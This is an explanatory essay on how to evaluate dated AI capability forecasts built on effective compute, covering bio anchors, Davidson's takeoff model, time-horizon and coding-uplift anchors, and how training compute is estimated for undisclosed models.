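# Evaluating Dated AI Capability Forecasts When Effective Compute Cannot Be Measured Reliably

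## What a compute-based forecast claims and what is needed to judge it

A compute-based forecast uses projected computing power to predict when AI will be able to do some specified thing. The forecaster estimates how much computation developers will use to train their models, adds the expected gains from better software, and converts the total into a date. It can be hard to determine afterwards whether the forecaster was right. On the online platform Metaculus, forecasters gave a 90% chance that the US government would find, before 2026, that a model had passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in training (*Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained*, 2024). Metaculus later annulled the question, withdrawing it without an outcome and leaving all forecasts unscored.

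Resolution is the decision on what happened, and no one can score a forecast without it. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Under the rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a 90% forecast earns 85 points if the event happens and loses 232 if it does not. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. An annulled question affects neither a forecaster's score nor their calibration.

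### The quantities

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, before any adjustment for better software. During training, a developer runs examples through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the count rises with the number of parameters and the number of examples. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute is typically proportional to the product of the two, and 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters. The Commission uses training compute to decide which models fall under its rules, but acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

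In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated the cost of 10^26 FLOP. An H100, then Nvidia's newest training chip, performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second at low numerical precision. At 40% efficiency, it performs 8 × 10^14 a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 34.7 million chip-hours, which costs about $69 million at $2 an hour. Ten thousand H100s would need about 145 days.

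The software efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If an old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. Researchers often call this algorithmic progress, but according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that name is probably a misnomer because better data may account for most of the gain.

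Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain:

effective compute = *f* × training compute

If the old method needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a given performance and the new one needs 10^24, the new method is ten times as efficient. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, and should get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that a gain measured at one scale holds at a larger one. Effective compute also depends on which old method is used for comparison.

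Since these quantities grow by large factors, forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their OOMs. If training compute grows by 1.5 OOMs and software contributes another 2.5, effective compute grows by four OOMs, or 10,000-fold.

### Three claims in one sentence

The forecast "by 2027 effective compute will have grown 10,000-fold, so AI will do a researcher's job" is invented, but its form is familiar. It contains three predictions, and an observer would need different evidence to judge each.

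The first half is an input milestone, a statement that a quantity such as training compute will reach a specified level by a date. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* sets the level at 10^27 FLOP and the deadline at 1 June 2027. Barnett's (2020) *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* asks about the number of parameters instead. The Metaculus community gave that question a 90% probability as well, and it resolved Yes in March 2022, so some input milestones can be forecast and resolved. The milestone in the invented sentence is harder to judge than either of these because its unit is effective compute. A judge would need the growth in training compute and the software efficiency gain, as well as a starting year and a reference method, neither of which the sentence supplies.

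Without its claims about compute, the forecast is a capability milestone, a statement that AI will do a specified thing by a date. In this case, the milestone is that AI will do a researcher's job by 2027. People could argue at length about which researcher, how much of the job, and how well, but they would not be arguing about FLOP. Once they agreed on a test, someone could run it and report the result without knowing anything about training compute.

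The word "so" implies a conditional forecast, a statement of what capability will follow if compute reaches a given level. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this kind of forecast about time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper combines this rule with OpenAI's projections of its own compute to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress.

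Unlike the other kinds of forecast, a conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition isn't met. Metaculus hosts such forecasts in pairs. In one pair, twelve forecasters estimated when AI that can develop AI software would arrive. They expected it in July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not. The United States imposed no such restriction, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast, and its accuracy can't be tested.

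The table shows what an observer could conclude about the invented sentence, depending on what happened and what the observer could find out.

| Did effective compute grow 10,000-fold by 2027? | Can AI do a researcher's job by 2027? | Input milestone | Capability milestone | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right | Held in this case |
| Yes | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
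| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Untested |
| No | No | Wrong | Wrong | Untested |
| Unknown | Yes | Open | Right | Open |
| Unknown | No | Open | Wrong | Open |

Evaluators can check whether AI can do the job without knowing how much effective compute has grown, but they need that figure to judge the input milestone and the conditional forecast separately. If growth is unknown and AI cannot do the job, at least one of them was wrong, and no one can tell which. The forecaster can then blame slow growth and keep the theory that linked growth to capability. If AI can do the job, the forecaster got the date right, but possibly by luck. Effective compute may have grown only 100-fold, with the capability requiring less than expected, or a million-fold, with the capability requiring more. Anyone deciding whether to trust the same method for a later date would want to know which of these happened.

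Even if we knew exactly how much effective compute would grow, we would still have to argue for what that growth implies about capability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median forecast of about six orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, a factor of about a million, in the first year after an AI company fully automates its own research. It then has to address what that increase would mean for capability.

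### Why the figure may be missing

Developers know some compute figures that they keep secret. A developer can calculate its training compute from the number of chips, the hours they ran and how efficiently they ran, as Clark did, but using records instead of assumptions. Outsiders have to estimate, and when they can't, other estimates that depend on compute are affected too. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which estimates the pace of software gains, leaves out proprietary models that lacked good compute estimates, including OpenAI's o1. It acknowledges that a low enough compute figure for o1 would have made measured progress at that level of capability look slower. Uncertainty caused by secrecy is in principle the easiest kind to resolve, because one credible disclosure is enough, even years later. The RAND Forecasting Initiative accordingly gives developers'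 statements precedence over outside estimates.

Nobody seems to have measured certain other figures well, chiefly the yearly gain in software efficiency. The Epoch AI essay gives a personal best guess of a factor of ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Estimating the gain from past models requires each model's training compute, its release date and a measure of capability that stays informative for years. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, tend to saturate too soon for that. Public data are especially thin on post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. The essay acknowledges that some researchers inside the companies may know more than they publish. But no company has this number on record as it does its chip-hours. Measuring it would require experiments, ideally at much larger scales than academic budgets permit.

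We can work out how much this matters for the invented sentence if we assume a constant yearly software gain and a starting year of 2023, which gives effective compute four years to grow 10,000-fold.

- At a gain of 2 a year, software contributes a factor of 16, and training compute must grow 625-fold, or fivefold every year, to make up the rest.
- At 10 a year, software delivers the whole 10,000-fold and training runs need not grow at all.
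- At 50 a year, software alone delivers more than six million-fold.

So complete and honest training-compute figures would not settle whether the growth was 10,000-fold, but they might settle a more careful claim. If the figures showed 625-fold growth in training compute, "within a factor of ten of 10,000-fold" would hold across the whole interval from 2 to 50, while "at least 10,000-fold" would stay undecided.

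A worse problem is that effective compute may have no single value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the LSTM, an older neural network design for processing text, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. The efficiency gain from switching designs grew with scale, so it differs for models of different sizes.

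From this they concluded that the measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the network works on any given input, efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The same series has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so measured against them its efficiency does not grow. The 63% figure is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most about 29 million parameters, and better experiments could well change it. The growth rate would still depend on the baseline, as it does whenever one method's advantage over another changes with scale.

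Efficiency gains are also hard to quantify when a capability is new. In an early analysis of efficiency in image recognition, OpenAI noted that the breakthrough that first creates a capability may have reduced the compute needed from a totally infeasible amount to a merely large one. The old method might not have achieved the capability with any amount of compute available in practice, which would leave no clear baseline for calculating the gain.

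Even training compute, the more solid of the two factors, sometimes depends on a counting convention. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, but European regulators also count the larger model's, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). DistilBERT's training compute is therefore 3% of BERT's by the usual count and 103% by the regulators' count. These figures differ about 34-fold even though there is no doubt about how DistilBERT was trained.

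The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of metrology, calls this definitional uncertainty, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a quantity's definition. In practice, no instrument can reduce measurement uncertainty below this level. Lowering it requires a fuller definition, which for effective compute means specifying the reference method, the scale and the rule for counting distilled models. This makes the number checkable but somewhat less meaningful because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, steady growth measured against a fixed old method does not guarantee any progress over the models people use now.

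Metaculus distinguishes between two of these situations. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the truth is too uncertain, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. A question about one company's undisclosed training run could easily resolve as Ambiguous. A question about "the" software efficiency gain that didn't specify a reference method could be annulled, even if every developer disclosed its records.

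## How forecasters turn compute growth into a date

Forecasters need four numbers to get a date out of effective compute. E₀ is the effective compute of the leading model at the start, and E∗ is the effective compute they think the milestone requires. The other two are the yearly growth of training compute, gC, and of software efficiency, gA, both in OOMs. The wait is the distance still to cover divided by the combined speed:

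years to the milestone = (log₁₀ E∗ − log₁₀ E₀) / (gC + gA)

### A worked example

Suppose that the leading model in March 2023 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that a forecaster expects AI to do a researcher's job at 10^30 effective FLOP, measured against the methods of March 2023. The gap is 4.7 OOMs, the difference between the base-10 logarithms 30 and 25.3. If training compute and software efficiency each grow by half an OOM a year, effective compute grows by one OOM a year and reaches the threshold in 4.7 years. The table keeps gC at 0.5 and varies only the software gain.

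| Software gain per year | gA | Years to the milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.3 | 5.9 | Early 2029 |
| 3.2-fold | 0.5 | 4.7 | Late 2027 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.1 | Spring 2026 |
| 50-fold | 1.7 | 2.1 | Spring 2025 |

The first and last rows use the ends of the 80% interval in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and their dates for the same milestone are almost four years apart.

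An error in the starting level moves the date less. If the model really took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the gap shrinks by log₁₀ 3, or 0.48 OOMs, and at one OOM a year the milestone arrives about half a year sooner. A tenfold error in E∗ moves the date by one year. At a given growth rate, these shifts don't depend on the size of the gap, but an error in the growth rate itself moves the date more when the gap is larger. With a gap of 9.4 OOMs instead of 4.7, the dates for a 2-fold and a 10-fold software gain would be five and a half years apart instead of less than three.

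The formula assumes constant growth, which can't last, since spending on training would eventually exceed the world's income. Published models therefore tend to cap growth. Many also replace single numbers with ranges. In a 2023 model, Epoch AI drew each input at random from a range, then multiplied software efficiency, spending and FLOP per dollar for each year until the product exceeded the requirement. It repeated this many times and took the share of runs that had reached the milestone by a given year as the probability of reaching it by then. The median was 2029, with a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2025 and a 10% chance of not reaching it until after 2084.

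### Where the requirement comes from

E∗ is the strangest of the four numbers because it describes a model nobody has trained. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. TAI means AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used the human brain as a guide. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but the computation that went into "training" it can be counted in many ways, of which Cotra used six.

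| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network about as powerful as the brain that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same computing power, with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
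| Medium-horizon network | The same network, with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network, with feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolutionary figure is too low. That figure is a product of rough guesses. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each performing about 10^4 FLOP a second, roughly as much as a nematode worm. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

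For the three network hypotheses, training compute is the product of three factors: the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, the seconds of experience in each data point, and the number of data points. The second factor is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. In customer service it might be a few minutes at most, the length of a phone call. If the model needs abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, it could be years. The compute requirement grows in proportion to the horizon length, which Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

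Epoch AI's 2023 model got its compute requirement from a scaling law instead, an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data. The modellers asked how good a model's predictions must be before a human judge would need to read a whole scientific paper's worth of text to tell its work from an expert's, and then calculated the compute needed for such predictions. The calculation includes a factor for how much slower human judges are than ideal ones, which Epoch AI described as perhaps the most subjective parameter of all. Its median value, 53, came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. Because the result was an upper bound, the modellers also shrank its distance above 10^25 FLOP, measured in OOMs, to five sevenths. This lowered a requirement of 10^32 to 10^30, which brings the date forward by two years if compute grows by one OOM a year.

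### Cotra's growth rates and Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra estimated the other side of the calculation, growth in effective compute, from trends in spending, chip prices and software. According to a summary by Epoch AI, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six OOMs. Better software halves the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, also up to a limit. In the formula, spending contributes 0.15 OOMs a year, prices 0.12, and software between 0.09 and 0.15. Together they add about 0.4 OOMs a year, so effective compute grows roughly 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, it would take more than 30 years to cover the 13 OOMs between the lifetime and evolution hypotheses.

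Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050, then revised it to 2040 in 2022.

In this model, AI has no effect on the speed of its own development. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, removed that assumption. In Davidson's model, AI systems gradually take over research on software and chips, and their early successes attract more investment. Both growth rates rise as the gap closes, so the simple division no longer works and Davidson had to simulate the economy year by year.

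This required a new parameter, the effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio of the effective compute needed for AI that could do every task in the economy to that needed for AI that could do a fifth of them. Davidson's central estimate in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* was 10,000-fold, or four OOMs. Partly capable AI has years to speed up research before it can do every task if the gap is wide, but almost no time if the gap is narrow. A reviewer of the report, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, named this gap and the total training requirement as the most important parameters. Davidson took the training requirement mostly from Cotra, so the uncertainty about horizon length also affects his estimate.

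### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

By 2026 a median of 2050 looked about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's later figures to find the mistake. Much of the comparison came from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. The two forecasters had been close on the growth of spending and of FLOP per dollar, although they had ignored that training runs were getting longer. But they had expected software efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 200%, which means it tripled each year. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it had grown 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, presumably because Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025.) Measured in OOMs, software accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

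The verdict on spending and prices applies to their growth rates, but Cotra's forecasts of their levels look less accurate. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared them with estimates Epoch AI had made by 2023 and with the forecasts of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Cotra's 2020 report forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, more than ten times the cost of the most expensive run Epoch AI had identified. The superforecasters forecast $35 million for 2024, which was already too low. Both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were also already wrong, though Cotra's, from 2022, was closer.

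The 30% for software rested on little evidence. Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They retrained later classifiers only until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the FLOP used. The most efficient model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months over seven years.

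That is a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra deliberately chose a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative model. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark such as image classification, but not for a model that doesn't exist yet. Measured in OOMs, roughly two thirds of the error was already present in the AlexNet figure, and this adjustment added the rest. Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress had received the least thought of the forecasting model's four main components.

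Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, also blamed the model's structure. Cotra had entered the efficiency and price trends as fixed values, so the output was too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Testing a range for each trend might have shown how much the output depended on them, though the answer would have varied with the range chosen. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was spending, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about software.

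Faster software may also explain less of the error than the post-mortem suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts Epoch AI's numbers into it. Crox made two changes. The first raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, with both compute and software growing faster. This moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The second cut the effective compute required from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which on its own moved the date to 2032. To get the lower requirement, Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, estimated their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more full automation would take. The two changes together gave late 2028, and an allowance for slower growth in later years brought the average to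 2030. The lower requirement therefore moved the date at least as much as the faster growth did, and it rests on the 2.5% guess, which Crox thought could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

The threefold software gain is itself in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put it at roughly three or four times a year, but Epoch AI has since suggested that it could be ten or more, and *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* arrives at the figure in its title for models that match a capability someone has already reached. Consider what these rates would mean for a model trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2026, in terms of 2020 methods:

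- At Cotra's 30% a year, its effective compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, below every one of the medians in the table of hypotheses.
- At threefold a year it is about 7 × 10^28, past the lifetime median only.
- At sixtyfold it is about 5 × 10^36, past the medium-horizon median, to which Cotra gave the most weight.

If the last figure were right, Cotra would have underestimated software progress far more than stated in the post-mortem. Cotra's compute requirement would probably have been too low as well, since it implied that a model with that much effective compute had a good chance of being transformative. These two large errors would have partly cancelled out. Without a reliable software figure, nobody can tell whether this happened or whether the requirement was about right and only the growth rate was wrong. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the twenty-year error is measured against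 newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

### Using something observable instead

Some newer models avoid guessing the requirement in FLOP. They take a measure of what AI can already do, relate it to compute, and extrapolate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker did this with time horizon, using two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

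Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the software multiplier that converts C into effective compute. F is an unknown function. In the second equation, X is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. More experiments speed up software progress, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

If X grows steadily, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If training and experiments also take fixed shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the first equation becomes:

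growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, which implies that γ was constant too. Everything that multiplies the growth rate of compute is then a single constant, which a forecaster can find by dividing the past growth rate of the time horizon by that of compute.

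This method doesn't require measuring software efficiency. It also tolerates some errors in compute figures. If an outsider's estimates are three times too high in every year, the growth rate is still correct and the forecast doesn't change. This matters because the paper's FLOP figures are based on OpenAI's spending and on guesses about which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how efficiently they ran. An error that grows over time would still distort the forecast.

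Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, growing from one hour to one working month (about 167 hours) takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take 14 months and the same increase would take 8.6 years. In the paper's own projection, OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028, which delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years because less of the progress happens before the slowdown.

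The result depends heavily on γ staying constant. To check this, the researchers examined two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members were trained with different amounts of compute but almost the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after correcting for how well each model balanced size against data. But the curve flattened somewhat at its upper end, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive. If returns are diminishing, long horizons will arrive even later than the paper projects.

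The other doubtful assumption would push the dates the opposite way. Software progress in the main model depends on experimental compute, not researchers' labour, so AI researchers cannot speed it up. The paper rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without more chips. In a variant that includes labour, a compute slowdown has its full effect only if labour growth also slows. If millions of AI researchers became available while chip supply stagnated, the delays could be much shorter.

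Even with a reliable trend, forecasters still have to decide which time horizon amounts to doing a researcher's job. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, ran into this problem with its own model, which originally used time horizon to estimate the effective compute needed to reach its main milestone, the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group wasn't sure that any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagreed strongly about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increased.

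In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, or anchors. The one it trusts most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In the simple version, with uplift *u* today, *u*∗ at the milestone, and a constant doubling time:

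months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((*u*∗ − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put today's uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months, which gives a wait of 21 months. Raising the target to 32, the median value in the full model, adds only four months. Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence about it conflicts. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. The research organisation METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of developers, which would lengthen it to between 33 and 44 months. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey average may be too high, because employees of an AI company were reporting how useful AI was to them.

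The second new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. It has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue is much easier to observe than uplift, but forecasters have to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute the company uses to serve customers, neither of which measures capability.

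The full model still uses effective compute. Each anchor sets the amount that an Automated Coder requires, and the model then simulates how quickly compute, human labour and AI's contribution to research will supply it. For Kokotajlo, the time horizon, uplift and revenue anchors all gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledged that their existing views might have biased them, and one of them had already seen the output of the simple uplift model.

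The project's dates also now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would leave them untested.

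## How outsiders estimate the training compute of undisclosed models

Every forecast of this kind starts from the training compute of an existing model, which developers often don't publish. Outsiders estimate it from the model's size, the chips that trained it, or its test scores. Many of the figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Its documentation, *Estimation*, describes a method for each kind of evidence.

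### Counting operations

The most direct method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more FLOP per parameter. If the developer trains on the data twice, every token counts twice.

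Only active parameters count because in a mixture of experts most of the network sits idle for any given token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion. With 30 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake would make the estimate about seven times too high. Epoch AI lists 5.2 × 10^25 as a preliminary figure because Meta was still training Behemoth at the time.

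Epoch AI prefers this method when the inputs are available, because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran. But developers of closed models often keep both inputs secret.

### Counting chips and hours

The second method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or each other, so large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%.

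OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip, an older Nvidia model. A V100 performs up to 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

It also had to assume the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster with fewer bits, so their peak speed depends on the format.

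The same calculation gives a rough figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described its training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the training time at 90 to 120 days but cites no source. Each of these Grace Blackwell GPUs peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, according to Nvidia's specifications.

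| Number format | 90 days at 30% utilisation | 120 days at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The lowest and highest results differ more than fourfold, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed the number of chips. Estimators could also have got the chip count wrong, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote of "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", which PC Gamer took to mean server racks. A rack holds 72 GPUs, so that reading would make every figure in the table 72 times higher. Brockman's statement makes clear that the unit was GPUs.

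Infobae also estimates that the run cost $500 million to $1 billion. That estimate can't be used to check the duration, because it is the number of GPUs multiplied by the same 90 to 120 days and an hourly price of $2.50 to $3.50.

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When the size and the hardware are both secret, estimators can use the model's test scores. They collect models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then find the point on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score. If *s* is the score as a fraction, C₅₀ the compute at which models score 50%, and *k* the steepness of the curve, the estimate is:

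log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₅₀ + (1/*k*) × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

If models score 50% on an invented benchmark at 10^24 FLOP and 80% at 10^25, *k* is about 1.39, and a score of 90% gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Small differences in score change the estimate much more near the top of the curve. Going from 50% to 52% raises it by 14%, but going from 96% to 98% more than triples it.

Epoch AI takes the median estimate across the available benchmarks. To test the method, it held out models with known training compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, compared with an actual 3.8 × 10^25, and more than four times the actual figure for DeepSeek-V2.

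The method assumes that the undisclosed model's software was about as efficient as that of the models on the curve. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because the newer model's better software would have made its compute look too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computation while answering.

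Benchmark-based estimates of training compute are useless for testing whether compute predicts capability, because they are derived from a curve that already relates the two. Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 × 10^25 FLOP with software twice as efficient as that of the models on the curve. The model scores as well as an ordinary one trained on 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so its compute is estimated at 4 × 10^25. Any model estimated this way falls exactly on the curve, however much compute its developer really used, so a strong relationship between scores and compute in such data would only reproduce the curve. The estimate also counts the gain in software efficiency as extra compute. The method therefore comes closer to estimating effective compute, with the models on the curve as the reference, than training compute.

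Epoch AI tells researchers to leave these estimates out of such analyses, and its dataset records the estimation method so that they can. But leaving them out removes many of the leading closed models, and the relationship may be different in the models that remain.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels. Since June 2024, each label has stood for a 90% interval, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The last column below converts the error into time, using the growth rate of training compute since 2020, which is fivefold per year according to *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026).

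| Label | Error either way | Interval around an estimate of 10^26 FLOP | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| Likely | 10-fold | 10^25 to 10^27 | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31-fold | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | 26 months |

Epoch AI can still rate a compute estimate Confident if the only assumed value is hardware utilisation, since its typical range is narrow. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported the chip and the training time but not the number format. The format could change the result fourfold, so the estimate may drop to Likely. Epoch AI's documentation uses the estimate for GPT-4 as an example of Speculative, because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports.

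Most compute estimates for the largest models are imprecise. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI labels GPT-4 "low-precision" on this list.

| Precision in the list | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 27% |
| Low-precision | 14 | 42% |
| Speculative, with a figure | 2 | 6% |
| Speculative, with no figure | 8 | 24% |

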